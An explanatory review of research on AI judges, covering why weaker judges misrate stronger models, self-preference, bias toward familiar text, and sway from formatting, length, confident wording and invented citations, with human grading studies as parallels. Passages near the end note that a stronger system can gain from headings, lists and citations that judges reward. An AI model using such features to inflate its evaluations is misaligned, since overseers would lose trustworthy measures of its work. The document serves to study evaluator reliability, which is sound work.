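In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. The human experts marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues found that this judge repeatedly accepted claims with partial or missing justification.

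These judges erred in the opposite direction from the ones that rejected correct answers to hard short-answer questions. The format may explain the difference. A judge that can't solve a short-answer question still produces its own answer and rejects any that disagree with it. When it checks a step in a proof, it has no answer to compare, so it has no reason to reject a plausible step. If so, the same weak judge could underrate a strong system on short-answer questions and overrate it on proofs.

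The results also give some support to the finding that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch, this time with expert marking in place of an answer key. Pandit and colleagues compared three judges, the same models that had written the solutions. All three found errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, easier to catch than errors by the other two. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges, both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, even though GPT-5 had written more fully correct solutions than Gemini. Three generators are too few to establish a precise relation between a generator's strength and how hard its errors are to catch.

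Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. When each of the three models judged its own solutions, it usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right and accepts all of them without checking them also judges 60% correctly. The comparison shows only that the models did better than blind acceptance on most problems.

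### When the weaker model is right

Many evaluations ask the judge to compare two answers. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had eight open models answer questions from three mathematics benchmarks, and used the models as judges too. The judge read a pair of answers and decided whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges often favour the answer in a particular position.

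When only the more accurate of the two models answered a question correctly, the four largest judges usually picked its answer, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was close to 100% on some pairs of models. When only the less accurate model was right, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The judges favoured the better model more strongly when the gap in ability between the two was larger.

Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features of style, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, without considering whether the reasoning was sound. But there are other possible explanations. If a strong model gets a question wrong that a weak one gets right, the question may also mislead the judge, which is usually a strong model itself. The weak model may also have reached the right answer through bad reasoning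 or, on the multiple-choice benchmark, by a lucky guess. Style and shared mistakes could both contribute, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The judges were much better at comparing models than at comparing individual answers. They consistently identified which of two models was more accurate overall, but when Stephan and colleagues used them to pick the better answer to each question, accuracy did not reliably improve. Having the judge answer the question too and taking the majority of the three answers worked better.

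A judge's preference for the better model's answers doesn't reverse the ranking of the two models, but it distorts the gap between them. It also makes the judge least reliable on questions the better model gets wrong, where the verdict matters most because a user who simply trusts that model would be misled.

### Does skill at solving predict skill at judging?

Developers often choose a judge by its score on ordinary benchmarks, assuming that a good solver is a good judge. This assumption broadly holds across models. Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation between how many questions a model could solve and its balanced accuracy as a judge. On questions of medium difficulty, the relation was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

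Solving skill and judging accuracy were less closely related on hard problems and on the easiest ones. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as solving skill rose. In one group of these problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally good judges. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. Finding a subtle flaw in someone else's argument evidently takes more than the ability to solve the problem.

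Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested eleven judges on 21 tasks, and again the better solvers were generally the better judges. They also tested, question by question, whether a judge is more likely to give the right verdict when it can answer the question itself, controlling for whether the answer under review was correct. The correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and below 0.5 in all of them.

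One reason is that the judges tended to accept answers whether or not they knew the correct one. All eleven accepted more answers than were correct, with an average excess of 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% at recognising other models' wrong answers on multiple-choice knowledge questions that it had itself answered correctly. The correlation rose considerably when Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference, which suggests that judges often fail to use what they know.

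Most of these judges were stronger than the models they judged. AI judges are therefore generally lenient on such questions, and researchers who test only weak judges could easily mistake this leniency for an effect of weakness. *Hard2Verify* provides better evidence for such an effect, because strong and weak judges marked the same proofs and the weak ones were far more lenient.

A developer choosing a judge from several models can reasonably start with the one that is best at solving the questions. But a judge's ability to solve a particular question is only a weak reason to trust its verdict on that question.

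### Judges trained on older systems' answers

Some developers train a model specifically to judge, using the answers available at the time. The judge then evaluates systems that appear later. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sorted the models that answered the problems into a weak tier of older or smaller models, which were right about 25% of the time, and a strong tier of newer or larger ones, which were right about 45% of the time.

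Each test paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same generator, and the judge had to choose the correct one. The researchers trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) as judges, using three training recipes. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate a teacher model's correct verdicts and explanations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts to favour the correct one. The third recipe combines the two.

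Let J_weak be a judge trained on the weak tier's responses and J_strong one trained on the strong tier's. Acc_weak and Acc_strong are a judge's accuracy on responses from each tier. Singh and colleagues define two measures:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on older systems' responses evaluates responses from newer systems. If the judge chose correctly on 60% of response pairs from the older, weaker systems and 54% of pairs from the newer, stronger ones, its FutureProof value would be −6 points. RefreshAdvantage is the gain in accuracy on the newer systems' responses from training a judge on those responses instead of the older ones.

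FutureProof was negative and RefreshAdvantage was positive for all nine combinations of base model and recipe. RefreshAdvantage was small with supervised fine-tuning and larger with DPO, where it reached 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 7.6 for Mistral-24B.

The judges' difficulty with newer systems seems to come largely from the mismatch between the responses they trained on and the ones they had to judge. A negative FutureProof value could also mean that stronger systems' responses are harder for any judge, but in eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the strong tier were more accurate on strong responses than on weak ones.

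Judges trained only on strong responses were almost as accurate on weak responses as judges trained on weak ones, and with DPO some were more accurate. Singh and colleagues also tested continual training, but only with DPO. In this method, a judge trained on weak responses is then trained on strong ones. FutureProof improved for all three base models, and for the two Mistral models the continually trained judge was nearly as accurate on strong responses as one trained on them from scratch. Nearly all the judges were still less accurate on questions they had not seen in training.

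The experiment shows that an outdated judge gets worse at telling a newer system's right answers from its wrong ones. It can't show whether that judge would score the newer system too high or too low. Both responses in each pair came from the same generator, so any general leniency towards strong systems cancelled out.

### Newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the experiments other than *Hard2Verify* mainly used questions with short answers. Today's systems make fewer mistakes on such questions, and the rates measured for Qwen2.5-72B or GPT-4o may not hold for current judges. Results on these questions are also weak evidence of whether a judge can distinguish a competent research plan or program from an excellent one.

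Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, repeated part of the comparison with somewhat newer models. They gave 200 questions from each of five benchmarks to seven generators, ranging from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Three small commercial models served as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini.

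The study measured how well the generators' explanations helped a judge reach the right verdict. Each judge assessed an answer first without its explanation and then with it. Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judge's first verdict was right. They then averaged the accuracy of the judge's second verdict across the four groups, weighting each group equally so that a judge could not score well just by trusting a generator that is usually right.

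On all five benchmarks, the most accurate generators tended to get some of the lowest scores, while the small model OLMo2-7B often got the highest. The difference came mainly from wrong answers, as in the earlier experiment with fifteen models. But this study didn't limit the comparison to questions that every generator sometimes got wrong. The strongest models probably made their errors on harder questions, and they would have made few errors on the easiest benchmark, so part of the difference may reflect the questions.

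The researchers also followed individual models through successive stages of training, which avoids comparing different model families. For Tulu3.1-8B on school mathematics, they looked at wrong answers that the judges had initially accepted. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's explanations led the judges to reject 71.7% of these answers. After further training on preferences, the figure fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all of a model's explanations more fluent, which removes signs that would have revealed its mistakes.

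More recent judges still make both kinds of error on longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with those of human experts on research and programming tasks. The judges had to decide whether a piece of work met each item on a list of requirements. They sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes rejected work for lacking something that wasn't on the list, such as a particular wording.

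The three judges had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the research tasks and 20.6% on the programming tasks. On programming, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while other judges were more permissive. Replacing one of these judges with another could therefore turn underrating into overrating with hardly any change in overall accuracy.

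## How AI judges treat unfamiliar and familiar writing

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right can still respond to its style. *Familiarity bias* means scoring text higher because it resembles text the judge has seen or would write, regardless of its quality. In a closely related error, *self-preference*, a model tends to favour its own outputs over equally good or better ones. Familiarity bias would hurt a stronger system that writes unlike the judge, and help one that has learned to write in a style the judge favours.

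### Perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. *Perplexity* measures how surprising the whole text is to that model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, as if the model faced 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The same text can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity for that model, because it writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability.

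*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggested that a judge's preference for its own responses is really a preference for predictable text. The study used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' responses. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models, three of which slightly undervalued their own responses.

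The researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4 because the necessary probabilities were unavailable, so they tested their explanation on six open chatbots. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than the human voters did. At a given perplexity, those four judged their own responses and other models' responses similarly. Perplexity also influenced Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more than it influenced people.

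These results are correlations, because Wataoka and colleagues did not rewrite any response to change its perplexity. Predictable text may also be clearer or more accurate. The human votes control for this only to the extent that the voters could recognise quality.

Later work found a smaller role for perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare pairs of answers, some in the same language and some in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for at most 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Perplexity therefore doesn't capture everything that makes a text familiar to a judge, or at least everything that makes the judge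 favour it.

### Justified and harmful self-preference

A good model that usually prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with known answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and programming problems with tests. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if it chose a different answer the second time.

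The most informative cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. The judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if the other one is.

Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and the answers they preferred were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem in these cases, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the knowledge questions. More capable judges made this error more often on both tasks, though the trend was less clear on programming.

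The two results are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a strong judge and a rival disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 95. If it picks its own answer on 94 of those 95 and on four of the other five, 94 of its 98 choices of itself are justified. A weak judge might be right on 50, and pick its own answer on 40 of those and on 25 of the 50 it got wrong. The weak judge makes many more harmful choices (25 versus four), but it makes them on a smaller share of the questions it got wrong (50% versus 80%).

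Chen and colleagues attribute the strong models' behaviour to overconfidence. Strong models may also fail mostly on questions that mislead them, and be misled again when they judge the answers. The scoring rule could contribute too, because a weak judge that often changes its choice when the answers are reordered will record many ties. This lowers its rate of harmful preference without making it better at finding the correct answer.

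A judge's failure on a question therefore matters more when its own answer is one of the candidates, because if the judge repeats its mistake, that answer will match it exactly. When judges assessed other models' answers, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a question and judging the answers to it.

It is less clear that the judge favours the answer *because* it wrote it. A judge that got a question wrong might be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this in reproductions of four well-known studies by comparing how the judge treated its own outputs with how it treated matched outputs from other models. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In half of the experiments, reported results lost statistical significance under this control. Earlier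 figures for self-preference, including GPT-4's gap of 52 points, may therefore largely reflect how hard the cases were to judge.

### A model's own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how judges treated wrong answers only. Six open models that process images and text answered medical questions about images from five datasets. The researchers saved the wrong answers unchanged and had each model judge all of them, including its own, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them.

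Even after the analysis adjusted for how permissive each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For a judge that accepts half of other models' comparable errors, that range means accepting about 70% to 90% of its own.

This is strong evidence that a model is worse at catching its own mistakes, but a preference for its own writing may not be the cause, since a short answer about an image has little style to recognise. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the original error. As judges, the models seem to have accepted many of these errors because they made the same mistakes again. The models were also small, and on general questions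 about images, five of them accepted far fewer wrong answers.

Larger models have the same difficulty with code. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write programs and then predict which tests each program would pass. GPT-5 predicted that its own programs would pass 128 of the 337 tests they had failed, or 38%. For programs by models from other families, the average was 1.9%.

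GPT-5 was also the best programmer of the twelve, and all the judges found better models' mistakes harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs by how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them. In four of the five groups where a comparison was possible, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs. A faulty program can fail several tests, so these 337 failures come from fewer programs, and the exact ratios are less certain than they look.

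The same study used the nine open models to test whether perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model rates a text, explains self-preference. The relation between the two varied between tasks, and the estimates for high-perplexity outputs were very uncertain because models rarely assign high perplexity to their own outputs. Self-preference was more closely related to whether a judge could recognise an output as its own. On the programming task, when judges recognised their own outputs, they were 1.88 times as likely to overlook failures in them as in other models' outputs. When they didn't, they were 0.72 times as likely.

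### Answers of equal quality

Most writing has no answer key, so in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to compare responses of equal quality on 100 open-ended tasks, such as explaining how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses from twenty other models out of 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own response and others rated equally good, seeing each pair in both orders.

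Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own response both times, minus a baseline: the rate at which it consistently chose a designated response when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

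Self-preference is common on open-ended tasks but far from universal. Neither the quality of a model's own responses nor its skill at telling good responses from bad ones predicted how neutral it was, so a developer can't assume that a more capable judge will be fairer.

The quality scores are a weak point. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling responses equal, although three human experts agreed with about 80% of the classifications on a set of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also does not remove the judge's taste in style. It counts each pair of other models' responses in both directions, so it measures how consistently the judge chooses. A model that likes bulleted lists and also writes in them would appear to favour itself.

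### Judges and systems that resemble each other

To show that judges favour models with similar mistakes, Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models. They measured similarity by how often two models agreed beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both choose the correct answer on 49% of questions and the same wrong answer on 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

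After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's score for a system and the system's similarity to the judge ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. It tended to be higher for small judges, so a weaker judge's score may depend more on whether a system shares its mistakes. This correlation doesn't establish cause, and it is based on answers to multiple-choice questions, with no measure of writing style. Shared false beliefs would produce it even between models that write very differently.

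Replacing the judge with one of a different design may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities and writes no explanation. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On six of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters. They may not have been underrating the texts, since the human raters could have been following conventions missing from the written criteria.

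### Formatting, length and false authority

Researchers can test the effect of style directly by rewriting a response without changing its content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. Soumik also paired responses with padded versions that were almost three times as long but added no facts.

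The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the other. Zero means no preference.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

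Formatting makes some text easier to read, so part of this preference could be reasonable. To check this, Soumik showed 30 of the pairs to two people, who preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to measure the human rate precisely, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

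The effect of length depended on the judge, but all five could recognise when a longer answer was better. Given a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

Style matters much less when one answer is clearly wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made wrong answers look better than correct ones. In one test, they gave the wrong answer equations, headings and labelled steps, and left the correct one in plain text. In others, the wrong answer sounded certain while the correct one sounded hesitant, or the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. The figures below show the share of 500 pairs in which each judge still chose the correct answer.

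| Judge | Better formatting | Confident wording | Invented authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% |

These judges are newer than Soumik's, which may partly explain why formatting sways them less. The tasks also differ, because Soumik's pairs varied only in style. Formatting seems to affect a judge's choice mainly when the options are otherwise about equal.

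Invented authority was much more effective, and it reduced Gemma 4 26B's accuracy to chance. A judge can ignore a heading, but to dismiss a citation it has to identify the claim as false or the source as possibly fake. Yin and colleagues did not report the judges' accuracy on the same pairs before the rewriting, so some of the errors may come from the questions rather than the rewriting.

### What a stronger system loses and gains

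The most direct test would be to rewrite a stronger system's answers in a weaker judge's style, keeping the content the same, and see whether the scores rise. None of these experiments did this. Yin et al. and Soumik changed the style of answers but did not compare stronger and weaker writers. Wataoka et al. and Goel et al. compared different systems but did not change their writing.

Pombal and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison of scores. They had twelve models answer medical questions and mark one another's answers against lists of requirements that doctors might set for a good reply. Because no ground truth was available, they used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. The table shows how much each judge's score for a system differed from the reference, on a 100-point scale, after subtracting that judge's average difference across all twelve systems.

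| Judge | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.6 | +10.9 | +3.9 | −12.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | +3.1 | −5.7 | −8.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +6.9 | +4.1 | −4.9 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +4.0 | +4.9 | −4.4 | −6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5 | +0.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | +4.6 |

GPT-5 was the best of the twelve systems according to the reference verdicts, but the smaller judges all marked it down relative to the others, while GPT-5 marked itself up. Weaker judges may be penalising a stronger system for unfamiliar writing, but compression, the narrowing of score gaps between systems, would produce much the same pattern. A judge that overlooks the same share of each system's failures gives Llama 4 Scout about twice as many undeserved passes as GPT-5, because Llama 4 Scout failed about 25,000 requirements and GPT-5 about 12,000.

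Compression can't explain everything in the table. Relative to the reference, Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher than it usually scores systems, and it scored the two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 points higher. Some form of familiarity probably contributes to this, though shared mistakes could produce the same result. Because the figures are relative to each judge's usual scoring, a lenient judge could score GPT-5 less generously than other systems and still place it above the reference.

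A stronger system can gain from style even if it differs from the judge in most respects. It only has to use features that the judge rewards, and headings, lists and citations are easy to produce. Formatting should help most when the answers are nearly equal in quality, as they often are when a judge ranks leading models. Citations and technical language could help most on claims that the judge can't check, where judges already miss more of a strong system's errors.

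## Experiments with people who judge work above their own skill

*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, and that these gaps distort their judgments in a consistent way. They overlook their own incompetence and fail to recognise genius in others. David Dunning, a social psychologist, calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator".

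The argument applies to tasks where doing and judging take the same knowledge. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), which disputes part of Dunning's account, gives the example of grammar, where telling whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one. A middling judge can see what is wrong with poor work. But excellent work differs from middling work exactly where the middling judge would have made mistakes, so the best performers should be the hardest to identify.

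A well-known logic puzzle shows how a weaker judge can mark a correct answer wrong. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, 7, B and 4. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over A and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 7 could. Many people choose A and 7, and if they then graded a classmate's paper, they would mark "A and 4" as a mistake.

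### Students who marked other students' tests

Dunning and his student Justin Kruger tested the idea in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), a paper best known for its findings about self-assessment. In the third study, students took a grammar test. Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter returned and estimated how many questions each of five other students had answered correctly. The researchers told them that the five students' scores had the same average and spread as the whole group's.

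The top students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students' estimates were off by a total of 17.4 questions over the five tests, or about 3.5 per test, compared with about 1.8 per test for the top students.

The groups were small, and the difference in correlation barely reached statistical significance. Neither measure shows the direction of the errors, because a marker could be off by 3.5 questions from being too generous, too harsh or a mix of both. The study therefore supports Dunning's premise that unskilled people judge less accurately, but not his conclusion that they underrate the best work.

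The students' later self-ratings provide some indirect evidence. After marking, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed their classmates were as good as they were. The bottom students had seen tests much better than their own, yet they didn't lower their estimates. They may not have recognised the better work, or may have recognised it but been reluctant to think less of themselves.

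A fourth study tested whether skill causes better judging. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten card puzzles like the one above, then gave a randomly chosen half of them a short training packet on solving such problems. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among those who had scored in the bottom quarter, the trained students judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students.

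Judging by coin toss would have averaged 5. The untrained students did worse because they had solved almost none of the puzzles but believed they had solved most of them. AI judges fell below chance on hard reasoning problems for a similar reason. Because the students were randomly assigned to training, this is good evidence that teaching people a task helps them judge work on it, although these students were marking their own work rather than that of someone more skilled.

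### The perfect paper

Dunning later ran a more direct test, which he described in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. Participants took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated the scores of other students, whose papers ranged from very poor to perfect. They correctly recognised a student who had 4 out of 20 answers right, but on average they thought a student with all 20 right had only 12 or 13. Offering participants up to $50 for correct estimates didn't improve their accuracy, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors.

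Dunning's explanation is that participants treated their own answers as correct and marked down anything that differed. A calculation shows that this could produce both results. Suppose a marker gets 60% of a set of four-option questions right and uses their own answers as the key. Suppose also that the marker's errors are unrelated to the other student's, and that the three wrong options are equally popular.

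| True score out of 20 | Average score from this marker |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 12.0 |

The marker accepts 60% of correct answers, and accepts a wrong answer only when they made the same mistake, which happens about 13% of the time. The poor student loses credit for some correct answers but gains about as much from mistakes the marker shares, while the perfect student makes no mistakes, so gains nothing back and loses eight points. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of underrating when they scored AI models against a less accurate model's answers.

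Dunning's participants underrated the perfect paper but judged the poor one accurately. This fits the answer-key explanation better than the noisy-signal model, in which a cautious judge pulls every mark towards the average. Such a judge would also have underrated the perfect paper, but would have overrated the poor one by a similar amount if the two were equally far from the average.

Part of the result is unavoidable because estimates are capped at 20 out of 20, so any error about a perfect paper must be an underestimate. The cap can explain the direction of the error but not its size, since a competent marker would have missed by a point or two rather than seven or eight.

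The figures also deserve less weight than those in a full research report, because the interview didn't include the number of participants or the spread of their estimates. Dunning and the psychologist Jeremy Cone studied how people recognize superior knowledge, but Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists no joint paper from 2015 onwards.

Asking more people won't help if most of them have the same blind spot. The sociologist Mato Nagel simulated elections in which voters couldn't recognise leadership skills better than their own. According to Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say*, the winners were always only slightly better than average. The result depends on Nagel's assumption, which is more extreme than the evidence supports, but it illustrates Dunning's warning that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead when too few people can identify the best idea.

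### Does regression to the mean explain it?

Many statisticians and psychologists doubt Kruger and Dunning's more famous finding, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Critics attribute much of this pattern to regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

Scientific American illustrated the objection with random data. On average, people in the bottom quarter of a group outperform 12.5% of it. If everyone guessed their own rank at random, the bottom quarter would guess 50% on average and seem to overestimate themselves by 37.5 points. The top quarter would seem to underestimate themselves by the same amount, even though no one in this example is especially blind to their own incompetence.

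Dunning replied in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) that the standard corrections for regression shrink the effect only a little. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024) likewise summarises earlier work in which correcting for unreliable measurements changed the results only slightly. The dispute continues, partly because people also tend to think themselves better than average, which adds to the apparent overestimation among the lowest performers.

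The objection is much weaker against the experiments on judging other people. Luck can make a student's test score a poor measure of ability, but the participants were estimating the score itself, which the researchers knew exactly. Luck in the original grammar test would have put some able students in the bottom group and some weaker ones in the top group. That would have made the two groups of markers more alike, so it can't explain why one group marked better. The training experiment avoids the problem because it assigned participants at random.

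Regression also affects these experiments in another way, because judges who can barely tell good papers from bad ones tend to give marks near the middle. In research on self-knowledge, critics treat the same pattern as a statistical artefact that can be mistaken for a psychological effect. Whatever the cause, a student whose excellent paper gets a middling mark has still been misrated.

Critics also dispute why skilled people judge better. Dunning told Nautilus about researchers who statistically separated the ability to do a task from the ability to judge it, and found that high performers were then no better than low performers at judging their own work. Dunning objected that expertise helps with both at once, and that nobody can separate them in real life. If the critics are right, experts may judge well simply because they know more of the answers, without any special insight into quality.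 A developer choosing human raters would then still want experts, but only for questions whose answers they know.

### A meaningless equation

The unskilled judges in these studies could compare the work with their own answers, but the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson studied readers who had nothing to compare it with. After moving from pure mathematics into social science, Eriksson came to suspect that researchers in fields with little mathematical training were too in awe of mathematics.

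For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

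The table shows how much higher readers rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All readers | 200 | +4.7 |

The results for the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but those for the other two are unlikely to be. The overall effect is modest, since the gap between a reader's two ratings typically varied by about 21 points between readers.

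Both papers were social science, so the readers with the most relevant degrees were among those impressed by the equation, and most of the unimpressed readers came from more distant fields. Knowing the general subject evidently didn't stop readers from being impressed by a part they couldn't check. Experience didn't either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

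Eriksson points out that the experiment didn't test whether mathematical training, the obvious explanation, caused the difference between fields, since people who choose technical degrees may differ in other ways. The technical readers also took off hardly any marks for the nonsense. They may have spotted it and thought it unimportant, or skipped the sentence.

Related experiments give mixed support to Eriksson's result, which comes from a single sentence added to two abstracts. Eriksson cites a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues in which non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive, but Dragicevic and Jansen could not reproduce this in 2018.

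Superficial cues can mislead skilled judges too. In the experiment reported in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, people involved in a scientific conference rated reviews of research papers, including some reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. The lengthened reviews scored 4.29 on average, against 3.73 for the originals. Both ordinary reviewers and meta-reviewers, who weigh up several reviews of a paper, preferred the longer versions. These judges were competent to write such reviews themselves, so lack of skill can't be the main reason for their preference.

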